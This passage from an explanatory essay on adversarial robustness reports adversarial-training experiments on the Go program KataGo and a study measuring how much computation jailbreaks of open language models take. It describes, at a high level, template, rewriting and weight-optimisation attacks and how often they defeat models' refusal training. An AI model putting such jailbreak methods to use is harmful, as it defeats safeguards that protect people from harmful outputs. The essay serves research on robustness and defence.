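- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
- They also built a Go program around a transformer, in case the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points.

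How well a Go program plays also depends on how far it searches before each move, measured in visits. KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits. The table gives the new adversaries' results. One figure, for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, comes from the research group's own summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended program | New adversary | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
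| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
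| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Both kinds of adversarial training worked against the attacks they covered. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, and after nine rounds it beat all the earlier adversaries in nearly every game if it searched enough. But most of the successful new attacks were variants of the ring attack, and a person who can defend against one variant can defend against the others just as easily. KataGo had trained on many examples in which rings decided the game, but it still had not learned the general defense that amateurs learn easily.

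The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended KataGo, and the adversary from the ninth round used 26%. However, the defended program's total includes learning to play Go in the first place. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so repairing a known attack takes relatively little computation, and most of the defender's computation goes to finding the next one.

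*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network lowered the probability of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 existing games from the earlier research, so the figure does not measure how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

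### A few bugs or a large field of them

In *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the original attack, one commenter described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concept of a safe group, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train another adversary, however many the developers fixed.

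KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested in the same discussion how the flaw arises. To judge whether a group is safe, a player has to count its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu thought the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone, a simple method that gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. A more accurate method would hardly have improved the network's results in training. If he is right, KataGo is in much the same position as a learner that has to choose between "greater" and "greater or equal".

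Two months after the ring positions entered the training games, Wu reported that KataGo's judgement of many of them had changed dramatically, but later adversaries showed that the improvement did not extend to every ring. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that there are combinatorially many ring positions. Rings vary in size, how much empty space they enclose, whether the stones inside them are safe, and whether they are racing to capture another group. Each combination can require different play, and games between copies of KataGo rarely produce any of them.

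According to Wu, an adversary probably finds one or two combinations that KataGo misjudges and keeps exploiting those, because finding others would gain it little. Each round of retraining then repairs one or two flaws out of a great many. This strongly supports the second possibility, at least for rings.

The "gift" attack exploits a different flaw, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, even though a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move. The rule almost never affects the result, and Wu found that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the rule changes. Because the damage appears within two or three moves, a deeper search can correct this mistake more easily than the misjudged rings.

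For addition, researchers could cover the rare hard cases by generating sums with every length of carry. Ring positions in Go differ in too many ways for this to work. Tseng and colleagues instead suggest attack methods that need less computation and would produce more varied adversaries, training methods that use many different opponents, and defences that update the program while someone is attacking it. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a fully robust Go program.

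### The cost of breaking a language model

Cryptographers usually estimate a cipher's work factor, the amount of computation an attacker would need to break it, rather than claim that it is unbreakable. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Evaluations commonly report the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. If one model complies with every request on the first attempt and another on the tenth, the attack's success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times as many attempts.

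Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count the arithmetic operations that an attack uses, including those needed to run the target model and to judge its replies. Their main measure is the average number of operations per request when the attack has succeeded on half the requests. They tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, with at most ten attempts at each. One attack used ready-made templates, another used a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and a third used the target's weights to optimise the prompt.

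The table gives this measure in trillions of operations, with the success rate after ten attempts in brackets. A dash means the attack's success rate never reached 50%.

| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 399.7 (73%) |
| Tulu 3, before instruction training | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
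| Tulu 3, after imitating good answers | 52.4 (50%) | – (42%) | – (31%) |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 503.6 (54%) |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | – (36%) |
| The same Qwen3 with extra safety training | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189.0 (67%) |

The larger Qwen2.5 model resisted optimisation better than the smallest one, but templates still worked on 94% of requests. More training did not always help. Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage of instruction training, in which it imitated good answers, and two later stages made it easier to break. Extra safety training made Qwen3 more resistant to templates and rewriting but less resistant to optimisation. The effort needed to break a single model also varied by a factor of up to five between types of harm, so a model that is hard to break on average can still be easy to break for one type.

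All these attacks take very little computation by the standards of cryptography. Even the optimisation attack took only three to ten hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request.

The figures are also upper limits, because a better attack may take less work. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others of 12 defences whose original reports gave attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time. As with ciphers, an estimated work factor therefore reflects only the attacks people have tried.

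These results don't establish how secure the largest commercial systems are. The tested models are small, and the attacker had direct access to them. A company that runs its own model can also filter requests and block users who repeatedly try to break it.

### Whether a rising cost is enough

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender only needs to make attacks expensive enough to deter realistic adversaries, not to achieve perfect robustness. Security engineers usually think this way, and the approach works for many harms. If a spammer has to spend a dollar to get an email worth ten cents past a filter, the filter is good enough even though it still makes mistakes.

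The comparison with encryption does not hold when an attacker can reuse a failure. Breaking one person's encryption key does not reveal anyone else's, and the victim can choose a new key. A flaw in a trained model is present in every copy, so an attacker can spread the computation needed to find it over every use. Training the separate adversary against KataGo took about 1,400 days on a single processor, which is two minutes per game if the attack is used in a million games. An expert human player also learned to carry out several of the attacks, after which no more computation was needed.

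Ready-made templates show the same effect for language models. Someone had to discover them, but anyone can now copy them, and they took the least effort of any attack on every model in the table. The measure used by Ehghaghi and colleagues includes the effort of applying a template to a new request but not of inventing it.

A defender can repair each flaw as soon as someone uses it. The Go experiments suggest that this takes little effort, so a developer who controls a service and watches for attacks may be able to keep the damage small. But a developer cannot repair copies of a model that other people have already downloaded, or a flaw that nobody has noticed. A repair also comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, so for such failures the important quantity is the effort needed for the first successful search.

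The case for relying on failures being hard to find would be strong if each round of retraining multiplied the effort needed to find the next one, even for attackers who use new methods, while repairs still took little effort. It would be stronger still if the failure rate on ordinary inputs also fell. The case would be weak if the search effort levelled off, or if new searches found slight variants of old failures as easily as before.

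The Go results are mixed. When KataGo searched 256 visits per move, the separately trained adversary learned to beat the nine-round version sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary stopped improving at a 4% win rate, so the defended version had become much harder to beat in that setting. Yet the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The 4% win rate therefore reflects the limits of one adversary's training, since another adversary could still exploit KataGo's flaws.

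More computation at answer time helped in Go, but the defender has to do it on every move. Sixteen times as much search cut the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network from 65% to 27%. In the experiment with the separately trained adversary, quadrupling the search meant that a successful attack took slightly more than four times as much computation to train. Among language models, optimising an attack took 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the smallest version, but the larger model also takes 14 times as much to run. In both cases the attacker's computation grew only a little faster than the defender's. Encryption favours the defender far more, because each extra bit in a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's.
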